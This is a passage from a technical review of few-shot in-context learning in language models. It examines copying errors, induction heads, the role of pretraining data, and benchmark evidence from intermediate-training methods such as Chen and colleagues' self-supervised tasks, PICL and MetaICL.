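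Demonstrations can also come from the test passage itself. *Can Few-shot Work in Long-Context?* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DoubleDipper, which picks three paragraphs of the input at random and has a small model, Gemma 2 2B, write a question and an answer for each. These go between the passage and the real question. Each demonstration also gives the number of the paragraph that contains its answer, which prompts the answering model to do the same before it answers. The prompt contains no other passages, so the model could not copy a name like "Oliver" from an unrelated one.

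Across eight models and seven tests, DoubleDipper raised the average score by 16 points. But Cattan and colleagues also tried asking for the relevant paragraphs without giving any demonstrations. Averaging their results over the models separates the two effects:

| Prompt | All seven tests | People in rooms | Lost-in-the-middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 43.1 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
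| Also asks for the relevant paragraphs | 52.8 | 78.0 | 62.9 |
| DoubleDipper | 59.1 | 91.4 | 61.5 |

About 10 of the 16 points came from asking for the paragraphs, and about 6 from adding the demonstrations. Some of the gain may also reflect the form of the answers. HotpotQA measures word overlap, so a model that answers in full sentences will score badly even when it is right, and Gemini Flash scored only 10.0 without demonstrations. This matters less for the "people in rooms" test, which asks true-or-false questions about who is in which room. There, the demonstrations added 13 points beyond the request for paragraphs.

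On Lost-in-the-middle, where one of twenty passages contains the answer, DoubleDipper made no difference on average, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by more than five points. The main comparison also has no prompt with ordinary demonstrations, so it doesn't show that demonstrations from the test passage work better than demonstrations from elsewhere. Copying errors would also be harder to spot. If a demonstration for the library passage asked when the library opened and the model answered "1926" to a different question, the wrong answer would still be a span of the right passage.

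## Evidence from inside the model and from pretraining checkpoints

Yan and colleagues traced the tendency of models to repeat text to repetition in ordinary writing. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that at 31.7% of positions in their pretraining text, the correct token had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the model's window. Copying that token can therefore lower the training loss at these positions.

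### How an induction head copies

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a list of numbers for every token and updates it layer by layer. Its attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current token's list. Suppose the text so far is "Agnes Pell paid. Agnes", with each word as one token.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token's list a record of the token before it. The list for "Pell" now records that "Agnes" came before.
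2. At the second "Agnes", an induction head in a later layer looks for tokens whose lists record "Agnes" as the token before. It finds "Pell".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "Pell" as the next token.

This takes two layers because "Pell" and the second "Agnes" share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. To count as an induction head, a head must, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make it more probable. The model can't have memorised a random sequence, so the head must be applying a general rule.

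In the library prompt, the last token is the colon of "Output:". Colons also come before "Passage" and "Who", but induction heads can match several recent tokens, and "Output:" has occurred only before "Tobias" and "Agnes". Without using the library passage, an induction head would make both names more probable and, once the model had written "Agnes", would make "Pell" more probable too.

Olsson and colleagues found a similar error in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". As induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter", because it predicted "Dursley" again. It also got much better at completing later mentions of "the Dursleys".

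Induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. For large models, Olsson and colleagues found only correlational evidence. They measured the ability by how much the loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which is not the same as accuracy on a few-shot task.

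Induction heads don't do all the copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest one significantly reduced copying in three small models, but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, reduced copying at least as much. Models seem to develop induction heads because copying is useful. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and learned only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15.

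### Few-shot ability with less copying

If few-shot ability were just copying, a model whose training doesn't reward copying should lack it. Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, they excluded from the loss the 31.7% of positions where the next token could be predicted by copying. A quarter of the way through training, this model continued a repeated random sequence correctly only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Excluding the same number of positions at random had almost no effect (93.5%).

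They then tested both models on 34 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with five demonstrations each.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary model | Copyable positions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model lost 5.5 points when the correct answer could not come from a demonstration, so it had probably got some answers right by copying a demonstration that happened to match. On three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. The other model did better on most tasks when copying could not help. Both models were weak, and the main comparison uses one training run for each. The change also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

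### Parallel phrases in pretraining text

Ordinary text also contains pairs of phrases that share a pattern without repeating each other. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, a different group from Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls such a pair a parallel structure. In its example, a medical text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013", which has nearly the same frame but a different year.

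To find such pairs automatically, they assumed that training on one phrase should make a parallel one easier to predict. They took a small model with weights w, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase to get new weights w′, and calculated

$$\alpha=\log p(x\mid c;\,w')-\log p(x\mid c;\,w)$$

where x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text just before it. A large α indicates a parallel pair. To save computing, they took one step for each batch of 128 earlier phrases, so the method finds the stretch of text that helps rather than the exact phrase.

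They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token and trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. The table gives average accuracy on nine simple tasks, in points above chance, for prompts with between 64 and 128 demonstrations.

| Text for further training | 345 million parameters | 744 million | 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
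| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Parallel phrases disrupted | 16.7 | 24.3 | 24.0 |

Across four model sizes, disrupting parallel phrases lowered accuracy by 51% on average, compared with 1.5% for replacing the same number of random tokens. The loss was smaller in the larger models, at 37% and 38% for the two largest and 52% for the next. The average implies a loss of about 77% for the smallest, which has 117 million parameters. Accuracy fell by 38% even when the researchers left exact repetitions intact, so practice at copying doesn't explain the result alone. The models could still do the tasks after ordinary training on 128 examples of each, performing as well as models trained on text with random replacements.

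Replacing a token with noise does more than remove the parallel phrase, though. The altered text repeatedly starts a pattern and then breaks it, which could train a model not to use patterns at all. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose noise to make the models unlearn what they had learned, because training new models from scratch was too expensive. The experiment is good evidence that parallel phrases maintain few-shot ability, but weaker evidence that they create it.

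Pretraining therefore gives a model practice at two similar skills, repeating a phrase exactly and reusing its frame with new content. A few-shot prompt usually requires the second, and a copying error is an exact repetition where new content was needed. The self-supervised sequences that Chen and colleagues built in 2022 mostly train a model to reuse a frame.

### Switching off "copying neurons"

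Ali and colleagues used the vowel-counting task to look for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that make a model copy. They collected prompts on which the model gave a wrong number that was also in a demonstration. For each prompt, they calculated the gap G between the total probability of the demonstrated answers and the probability of the correct one.

A method called integrated gradients then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the gap. It raises the neuron from zero to its actual value v in 20 equal steps, and at each step measures how much a tiny further increase would change G:

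$$\text{contribution}=\frac{v}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\left.\frac{\partial G}{\partial w}\right|_{w=rv/20}$$

Here w is the neuron's value at each step of the sum. If every other neuron stays fixed, the sum approximates the difference between G with the neuron and G without it. A neuron with a large positive contribution favours the copied answers.

The researchers averaged the contributions over many prompts and set the weights of the top neurons to zero. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer at a time, and kept whichever setting counted vowels best on new words. They then tested the pruned model on 18 other tasks without adjusting it again. These are some of the results for OPT-1.3B with two demonstrations:

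| Task | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letter to lower case | 24% | 83% |
| Present tense to past | 29% | 45% |
| Singular to plural | 36% | 41% |
| Country to capital | 38% | 40% |
| Country to currency | 48% | 48% |

With four demonstrations, the original model already changed letters to lower case 94% of the time, so pruning helped it recognise the task from fewer demonstrations rather than teaching it the task. On tasks that required knowing a fact, such as a capital or a currency, pruning helped little and occasionally reduced accuracy slightly. For example, Bloom-560M's accuracy at naming continents with four demonstrations fell from 66% to 63%.

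Removing random neurons instead of the selected ones usually had little effect. One exception was GPT2-Small's accuracy at writing capital letters with one demonstration, which rose from 24% to 34% with random neurons removed and to 53% with the selected ones removed. Pruning also helped Mamba models, raising the smallest one's score on the same task from 9% to 73%. Mamba models have no attention heads, so an induction head did not cause the low score.

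These results suggest that some neurons hurt performance on several tasks, not just vowel counting. It is less certain that they do so by causing copying, because most of the results are accuracy scores, which pruning could have raised for other reasons. Ali and colleagues do report that copying errors fell on three tasks in three models. The input in all 18 tasks is a word, a letter or a short list, so the results don't show whether pruning helps a model use a passage better.

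### A test that separates copying from following the prompt

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues designed prompts in which copying and following the prompt's rules lead to different answers. Here is a shortened, invented example:

```
In this language:
one fim = fim-ka
many dorv = dorv-esh
big tal = tal-or
small pib = pib-lin
big one neeb = neeb-or-ka
small one grat = grat-lin-ka
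small many jolk = jolk-lin-esh
big many wesp =
```

The ending "-or" means big and "-esh" means many, so the answer is "wesp-or-esh". No line combines these two endings. The closest example is "big one neeb", which shares the first requested value, "big". A model that reuses both of that example's endings will answer "wesp-or-ka". The real prompts have two lines for each value and each demonstrated combination, in random order. The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't rely on anything it memorised in pretraining.

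Let p_r be the probability of the answer that follows the rules and p_c the probability of the copied one. Then

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r},\qquad m=\log p_r-\log p_c$$

If the copied answer has a probability of 0.03 and the correct one 0.01, P(copy) is 0.75 and m is −1.1. A positive m means the correct answer is more probable than the copied one. The measure compares only these two answers, and both can be improbable.

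The researchers also blocked attention from the point where the model answers to selected words, without deleting them. Blocking "-ka" in the closest example shows how much the answer depends on that example, and blocking "many" in the last line shows how much it depends on the request. They subtract the second effect from the first:

$$D=|\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}|-|\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|$$

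D is positive when the closest example has more influence than the request, and negative when it has less. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the closest ending moved m from −2.1 to +2.6, so the model switched to the correct answer. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested value moved m from +8.9 to −1.5, so the model switched to the copy. Blocking unrelated lines made little difference.

### Seventeen models

Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three were in between. The table shows seven of the 17. A model that ranked the four possible pairs of endings at random would put the correct pair first 25% of the time.

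| Model | P(copy) | Ranks the correct answer first | Writes it without being given options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

As with the counts of written answers, size alone doesn't determine whether a model prefers the copy. Pythia-12B preferred it, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. Size does matter within some families, such as Qwen2.5, where P(copy) fell from 0.86 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 7 billion.

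A high P(copy) doesn't mean that a model usually writes the copied answer. Pythia-410M stopped after one ending on 56% of prompts, and OLMo-2 7B, which favours the correct answer, did so on 63%.

The models that copied also used the request. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the requested value lowered m by about 2. In another experiment, the researchers ran a second prompt that asked for the other value, such as "one" instead of "many", and transferred the model's internal state at that word into the original run. The Pythia models then wrote the complete correct form 59% to 69% of the time when the prompt had already shown the newly requested combination, but at most 8% of the time when it hadn't. They could use the request to choose among combinations shown in the prompt, but could rarely build a new one.

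That may be why suppressing copying helps less here than it did for Ali and colleagues. Yang and colleagues neutralised the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia-2.8B by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts. Given the correct start of the answer, the model chose the correct next ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. But it wrote the whole new form on only 11% of prompts, up from 5%, and got worse at writing combinations the prompt had shown. OPT-1.3B could already change letters to lower case, so removing a tendency to copy was enough, whereas Pythia mostly couldn't write the new forms even with less copying.

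### When the preference changes during pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. In OLMo-2-7B's checkpoints, abilities appear at very different times.

| Pretraining tokens | What the model does by then |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Starts over 85% of its answers with the new word (here "wesp") |
| 76 billion | Picks the right ending for the first attribute alone at least 70% of the time |
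| 224 billion | Writes at least half of the combinations the prompt has shown |
| 338 billion | Picks the right ending for the second attribute alone at least 70% of the time |
| 336–630 billion | Depends more on the request than on the closest ending |
| 1.5 trillion | Ranks the correct new combination first more than 25% of the time |
| 3.6 trillion | Writes the correct new combination at least 15% of the time |

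Most of these dates come from curves fitted to the checkpoints, and the date for ranking moves to 1.8 trillion tokens with a new set of prompts. Even so, the request became the stronger influence hundreds of billions of tokens before accuracy passed chance, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this change.

Other models followed the same order less neatly. Seven of 17 training runs ended with accuracy above chance. In all seven, the request had become the stronger influence, at least briefly, by the time accuracy passed chance. Only three met all six of the researchers' criteria for the order of events. In OLMo-2-13B, the balance switched back before settling. In an older OLMo run, the balance stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, although fitted accuracy had passed chance at 1.6 trillion.

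The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than OLMo-2-7B needed to make the switch. The two models that Chen and colleagues used in 2022 were also trained on 300 billion tokens, so they may have been at a similar stage. But training on more text doesn't guarantee a switch. Amber-7B had not made it by 1.3 trillion tokens, nor had OLMoE-1B-7B by 5 trillion. The kind of text may also matter. In one run of OLMo-2-7B's second pretraining stage, which used a different mixture of text, just 5 billion tokens raised the share of correct new combinations it wrote from 17% to 22%. Yang and colleagues then trained models on text chosen to change this behaviour.

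### From made-up words to passages

The test resembles the library prompt in that an answer from a demonstration competes with the correct answer for the new case, as "Agnes Pell" competes with "Daniel Voss".

But the two tasks need different skills. The library answer is in the task input, and the model has to find and repeat it. In the made-up language, the task input gives only the request and a new word, and the model has to work out the endings from the demonstrations and combine them. Repeating the new word is the part of this test closest to answering from a passage, and OLMo-2-7B did it reliably after 11 billion tokens. A model could therefore be good at finding names in a passage but bad at combining endings in new ways, or the reverse.

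Results also depend on how the prompt presents the task. When Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with short codes, Pythia-2.8B's P(copy) fell from 0.73 to 0.38, so the same model leaned towards the correct answer. With these codes, OLMo-2-7B's switch to the request and its rise in accuracy came at about the same time instead of far apart.

Another version of the test used real Southern Quechua nouns, which take endings for possession and case. When each ending was a separate token, four Qwen models ranked the correct form first on at least 83% of prompts. In standard spelling, where tokens often run across the boundary between a noun and its ending, eight of the ten models managed only 1% to 10%. The other two, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reached 31% and 42%. The rules were the same in both cases, so low scores on such a test can reflect how a model divides words into tokens as much as whether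 it follows the prompt.

The same measurements would work on passages. In the library prompt, one could compare the probabilities of "Daniel Voss" and "Agnes Pell", then block attention first to "Agnes Pell" in the mill demonstration and then to the library passage. Repeating this over a few hundred such prompts, with answers the model could not already know, would show whether demonstrations or passages influence its answers more. Running the same test on Chen and colleagues' models before and after the extra training would show whether their relative influence had changed, even where the written answers had not.

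## Benchmark scores before and after intermediate training

Chen and colleagues' evidence consists of the four sample pairs and scores on two benchmarks. They took no measurements inside their models. The scores cover far more outputs than the samples do, but they measure only how good the answers were, so they don't show what was wrong with the bad ones.

### Natural-Instructions

Chen and colleagues tested eight Natural-Instructions tasks, two in each of four categories. The samples illustrate two of the categories, question generation and answer generation. The other two are minimal modification, in which the model must make a small change to a sentence, and verification, in which it must output particular words from the input, such as those that two sentences share. All scores are ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100.

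Besides the untouched model, the controls were three copies given different further training. One continued with ordinary next-token prediction on the same text. Another trained on eight other human-labelled tasks from the benchmark, such as writing and answering questions about passages. The third trained on labelled examples of the tested tasks themselves, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Extra training | Question generation | Answer generation | Minimal modification | Verification | Average |
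|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1.3 billion parameters* | | | | | |
| None | 40.9 | 32.5 | 74.0 | 27.8 | 43.8 |
| Next-token prediction | 41.1 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 25.2 | 43.7 |
| Other labelled tasks | 38.1 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 23.0 | 42.9 |
| Four self-supervised tasks | 43.9 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 28.6 | 45.5 |
| The tested tasks | 55.5 | 64.6 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 70.4 |
| *125 million parameters* | | | | | |
| None | 33.7 | 12.9 | 53.0 | 14.7 | 28.6 |
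| Next-token prediction | 34.4 | 13.4 | 53.7 | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| Other labelled tasks | 22.0 | 24.8 | 66.9 | 17.9 | 32.9 |
| Four self-supervised tasks | 16.9 | 14.6 | 70.1 | 18.9 | 30.0 |
| The tested tasks | 54.8 | 42.3 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 63.2 |

The larger model's average rose by 1.7 points. Next-token prediction left it almost unchanged, so more training on the same text doesn't explain the rise. The other labelled tasks lowered the average slightly, although they improved answer generation more than the self-supervised tasks did. The self-supervised tasks supplied roughly a hundred times as much data, so the comparison is uneven. With only 1% of that data, they also made the larger model worse than it was without intermediate training.

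Chen and colleagues write that self-supervised training gave the best average on both benchmarks, but on Natural-Instructions the smaller model scored higher after training on the other labelled tasks (32.9) than on the self-supervised tasks (30.0). The smaller model's net gain of 1.4 points includes a 17-point rise on minimal modification and a 17-point fall on question generation.

The rise in the minimal modification score may not mean that the smaller model learned to modify sentences. Suppose the input is "The ladder would not fit in the van because it was too long", and the reference changes only the last word. A model that copies the whole input gets 12 of the 13 words right and scores 92 without doing the task. All the published samples come from the larger model, so it is unclear whether the smaller one copied its inputs.

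Each task had only 100 test items, so each average covers 800 outputs, and Chen and colleagues give no margin of error. If the two models' scores on the same item typically differ by about 30 points in either direction, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a gap of 1.7 or more would arise by chance about one time in nine. For a single category, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. By that measure, the smaller model's loss in question generation is certainly real, and the larger model's gain in answer generation probably is. The larger model's other changes could be noise, since next-token prediction alone moved its verification score by 2.6 points.

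Chen and colleagues also added two more self-supervised tasks, restoring corrupted sentences and restoring a missing sentence. The smaller model's average rose from 30.0 to 31.7, the same 1.7-point difference as in their main result, but they conclude that the additions did not help.

### SuperGLUE

The second benchmark, SuperGLUE, tests language understanding with fixed answers. The model doesn't write anything freely. The experimenters compare the probabilities of the possible answers and take the highest. Chen and colleagues used five of its tasks, with five random draws of demonstrations for each. These are the larger model's scores, averaging the two measures where a task has two:

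| Task | Untouched | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 48.6 | 61.7 |
| MultiRC (is a proposed answer correct?) | 29.6 | 33.7 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| CB (the same, with three labels) | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| *Average* | *51.8* | *55.6* |

About two thirds of the gain comes from BoolQ, and that part looks doubtful. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's development set, which Chen and colleagues used for testing, are yes, so a model that always said yes would score about 62 without reading a passage. The trained model scored 61.7. The standard deviation across the five draws of demonstrations also fell from 2.3 to 0.3 after training, as one would expect if the model gave the same answer almost every time.

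One of the controls supports this suspicion. After training on other labelled SuperGLUE tasks, the smaller model scored 38.1 on BoolQ, again with a standard deviation of 0.3. Always answering "no" would score about 38. Training may have pushed one model towards "no" and another towards "yes". If so, the largest gain on SuperGLUE came from a model that had begun to ignore its input. Counting the "yes" answers would show whether this happened. The average gain on the four tasks other than BoolQ is about 1.5 points.

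### What the extra training taught

Intermediate training could have helped by teaching a model the layout of the prompts, the tasks or both. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues trained on sequences with the same layout but random outputs, such as a random sentence in place of the true next one. The larger model's Natural-Instructions average fell to 31.5, more than 12 points below the model without intermediate training, and its SuperGLUE average fell from 50.7 to 42.5. (The 50.7 is lower than the figure in the table above because the prompts were worded differently.) The researchers conclude that the model trained on true outputs had learned more than the layout.

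The conclusion is probably right, but random outputs are a poor test of it. When the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, the inputs don't help predict them, so minimizing the loss teaches the model to ignore the inputs as well as to follow the layout. The experiment does show that intermediate training can worsen as well as improve how a model performs a task from its prompt.

Training on next sentence generation alone is a fairer test of whether practice with the labels is enough, because the task amounts to ordinary text with "Input:" and "Output:" inserted. The smaller model's average went from 28.6 to 28.2 on Natural-Instructions and from 46.2 to 46.9 on SuperGLUE, so practice with the labels alone was not enough to improve its scores much.

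Chen and colleagues also trained the smaller model on each of the other tasks alone, and on three tasks at a time. Some of the resulting Natural-Instructions scores suggest why its question writing collapsed:

| Tasks in the extra training | Question generation | Answer generation | Minimal modification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 12.9 | 53.0 | 28.6 |
| All four | 16.9 | 14.6 | 70.1 | 30.0 |
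| Next sentence generation only | 32.3 | 12.5 | 54.0 | 28.2 |
| Masked word prediction only | 15.2 | 19.4 | 50.5 | 25.7 |
| Last phrase prediction only | 11.3 | 16.6 | 49.5 | 24.3 |
| Classification only | 8.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| All but next sentence generation | 10.5 | 18.7 | 46.5 | 22.7 |
| All but classification | 23.1 | 15.1 | 59.0 | 28.9 |

Intermediate training on the tasks with short outputs damaged question generation, but training on next sentence generation, the only task with whole sentences as outputs, did not. A model trained mostly to write phrases and labels may well write a phrase when the task calls for a question. After training on the classification task alone, the model probably answered nearly everything with a label word. Masked word prediction and last phrase prediction helped with answer generation, which requires a short phrase. Learning what kind of output to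 produce explains these results at least as well as learning to read the passage does.

The single-task scores don't account for minimal modification, though. No task alone raised it above 54.0, but all four together raised it to 70.1.

The wording of the evaluation prompts also mattered. Chen and colleagues had rewritten the SuperGLUE prompts to resemble their training sequences, and they compared these with the original GPT-3 wording:

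| Model | GPT-3 wording, before → after | Matching wording, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 48.4 → 47.2 | 46.2 → 51.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 51.8 → 51.1 | 50.7 → 55.6 |

When prompts used the GPT-3 wording, the extra training made both models slightly worse. The benefit thus depended on prompts that looked like the training data, even though practice with the layout alone had not produced it. Prompts laid out differently may not benefit.

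The change in scores also depended on the number of demonstrations. Without any, the larger model's SuperGLUE average rose by only 0.4 points and the smaller model's fell by 2.4. With one demonstration, the averages rose by 4.3 and 3.5 points respectively, and with several, by 4.9 and 4.8. Chen and colleagues infer that the training improved in-context learning in particular.

Adding a single demonstration lowered the larger model's average score from 49.5 to 46.5 without intermediate training, but raised it from 49.9 to 50.8 with the training. A single demonstration can lower scores if the model repeats its label, so the training may have reduced that kind of copying. It may instead have made the model less sensitive to the demonstration in general. Comparing each answer with the demonstrated label would distinguish the two explanations. There is no comparison of scores by number of demonstrations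 for Natural-Instructions, where the drifted and copied samples came from.

Finally, Chen and colleagues trained on the self-supervised and the other labelled tasks together, which gave the larger model its best average, 46.9. They call the two kinds of task complementary. In answer generation, the combined model scored 42.5, ten points above the untouched model, but training on the labelled tasks alone had already reached 41.6. The self-supervised tasks mainly kept the labelled ones from lowering scores in the other three categories, as they had when used alone. In those categories, the combined model scored within about a point of the untouched model.

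### A re-run on GPT2-Large

Gu and colleagues repeated the four-task training on GPT2-Large, an OpenAI model with 770 million parameters, as a baseline for their method. They tested few-shot classification on seven datasets and text generation on 105 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a larger successor to Natural-Instructions. Each generation task came with a written instruction and two or three demonstrations.

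| Extra training | Classification, 4 demonstrations | Classification, 8 demonstrations | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 58.2 | 34.3 |
| Next-token prediction | 57.2 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| Four self-supervised tasks | 51.4 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| MetaICL (labelled tasks) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 35.3 |
| PICL | 64.4 | 63.9 | 37.6 |

Training on the four tasks lowered all three averages, while ordinary next-token prediction raised them. Gu and colleagues suggest that practising the classification task's labels, "True" and "False", biased the model's outputs. The original task had other labels too, so this explanation could apply only if the re-run used a version with fewer labels.

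Even then, label bias would not easily explain the fall in classification accuracy. Gu and colleagues compared only the probabilities of each dataset's own labels, so a bias towards "True" could not produce a wrong answer when the choice was between "Negative" and "Positive". SST-2 and MR both contain sentences from film reviews and had identical prompts and labels. A general preference for one label should have changed accuracy on both in much the same direction, but with four demonstrations, the training lowered it on SST-2 from 67.5 to 55.0 and raised it on MR from 50.3 to 59.7.

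The explanation is more plausible for the written tasks, where a model can write "True" in place of the required answer. In the original study, leaving out the classification task recovered about 6 of the 17 points that the smaller model had lost in question generation. But labels don't seem necessary for such a fall. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen paragraphs joined together, without labels, its Super-NaturalInstructions score dropped to 29.3. In both cases, the text before each new example or paragraph was usually about something else. Such training might teach a model to give less weight to earlier text, including the instruction. This can't fully explain the results either, because the same random paragraphs slightly raised classification accuracy, from 55.2 to 56.7.

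Differences in prompt wording may explain more. Gu and colleagues' classification prompts used "Sentence:" and "Label:", or "Passage:", "Question:" and "Answer:", while the training sequences used "Input:" and "Output:". In the original study, the SuperGLUE gain also disappeared when the wording did not match. GPT2-Large can process only 1,024 tokens at once, half as many as the original models, so each training sequence had room for about half as many examples. Gu and colleagues also describe searching for good training settings for their own method, but not for the re-run.

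The two studies share a few datasets, and their results on these differ less than the averages suggest. On RTE, the training raised accuracy by 1.2 points in the larger original model and by 1.4 points in GPT2-Large with four demonstrations. On CB, it raised the original model's accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered GPT2-Large's by 4.7. Three of the original eight writing tasks are also among the 105, but Gu and colleagues report no separate scores on them for the re-run.

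The re-run used a different model and different prompts, so it is not a close replication and doesn't refute the result for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It does show that the benefit is fragile, since intermediate training made the other model worse.

### PICL: paragraphs that share a task

Gu and colleagues' own method, PICL, looks for paragraphs in ordinary text that happen to perform the same task, rather than constructing inputs and outputs. These paragraphs are like parallel phrases, but longer. One group has three short entries on footballers, each giving a name, date of birth, nationality and position. A model that has read two of the entries can predict the form of the third, though not the facts.

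To find such groups, the researchers trained an encoder, a model that turns each paragraph into a list of numbers. They used examples from 37 labelled datasets, for which they knew the task. Let z be one example, z⁺ another from the same task, z⁻ one from a different task and E(z) the encoder's list for z. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{E(z)\cdot E(z^+)}}{e^{E(z)\cdot E(z^+)}+\sum_{z^-}e^{E(z)\cdot E(z^-)}}$$

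The dot product is large when two lists are similar, so the loss is small when z is closer to z⁺ than to any z⁻. Some of the z⁻ examples deliberately paired z's instruction, such as "Guess the sentiment", with a summarisation example, so the encoder couldn't succeed by matching the instruction's wording.

The researchers then applied the encoder to 80 million paragraphs. For each paragraph z₀ they retrieved the 20 closest, z₁ to z₂₀, and joined as many as would fit into 1,024 tokens. An average sequence held about 12 paragraphs. A filter removed sequences whose paragraphs did not help to predict one another:

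$$s=\frac{\log P(z_k,\dots,z_0)-\sum_{i=0}^{k}\log P(z_i)}{\text{length in tokens}}$$

P is the probability that the unmodified GPT2-Large assigns to a text. Suppose three paragraphs have separate log probabilities of −300, −310 and −290, which add up to −900, and the joined text has a log probability of −840. If the joined text is 450 tokens long, s is the difference of 60 divided by 450, or about 0.13. The researchers kept sequences with s above zero and discarded about 24%.

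The filter doesn't distinguish paragraphs that share a task from paragraphs that repeat each other. Two near-identical news reports would also predict each other well, and training on them would teach the model to copy.

The loss included every token, and the researchers gave equal weight to ordinary next-token prediction on whole documents. PICL gave the best averages in the re-run's table. GPT2-Large even did slightly better with it than an untouched model of 2.7 billion parameters, which scored 59.9 in classification with four demonstrations and 37.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions. The way of choosing paragraphs made much of the difference:

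| How PICL's paragraphs were chosen | Classification, 4 demonstrations | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.7 | 29.3 |
| By shared words | 59.2 | 34.5 |
| By similar meaning | 59.0 | 35.0 |
| By task, encoder trained on 7 datasets | 61.6 | 35.4 |
| By task, encoder trained on 37 datasets | 64.4 | 37.6 |

Grouping by words or meaning barely improved on the untouched model's score of 34.3 on the written tasks. Most of PICL's gain there depended on the encoder, which relied on human-labelled data, so PICL is not purely self-supervised even though the language model itself trained only on plain text. PICL also needed 64 V100 processors for most of a day, whereas the original four-task training of the larger model needed two of them for three days.

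### MetaICL's gains and their limits

In the same comparison, MetaICL was trained directly on the 37 labelled datasets that PICL's encoder used. PICL did better on 77 of the 105 written tasks. MetaICL did best relative to PICL on yes-or-no tasks, whose labels were in its training data. It did worse where the labels had the same meaning but different wording, such as "Correct" and "Wrong". This is better evidence of label bias than the re-run of the four tasks.

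The original MetaICL experiments also show how much scores depend on the match between training and test tasks. Min and colleagues divided 142 datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways and used GPT-2 Large with 16 demonstrations. As a control, they trained and tested another copy on the same tasks without demonstrations.

| Training tasks → tested tasks | Untouched | Trained and tested without demonstrations | MetaICL |
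|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 38.2 | 35.6 | 43.3 |
| Classification → classification | 37.4 | 37.3 | 43.4 |
| Other tasks → classification | 37.4 | 36.8 | 38.1 |
| Question answering → question answering | 40.1 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 40.1 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Other tasks → does one sentence follow from another? | 34.0 | 40.7 | 49.0 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase detection | 33.7 | 30.6 | 33.1 |

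MetaICL clearly helped in four of the seven cases. In the other three, where the training tasks differed in kind from the test tasks, it had little effect or did slight harm. For question answering after training on question answering, the version without demonstrations did almost as well, so demonstrations contributed little to that gain.

A variant of MetaICL that uses channel scoring, as Lyu and colleagues did, improved scores more consistently. It scored 1 to 15 points higher than an untouched model with the same scoring method in all seven cases. But in every task the model chose from a list of answers, so neither version could drift or answer with a name from a demonstration's passage.

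### Related documents during pretraining

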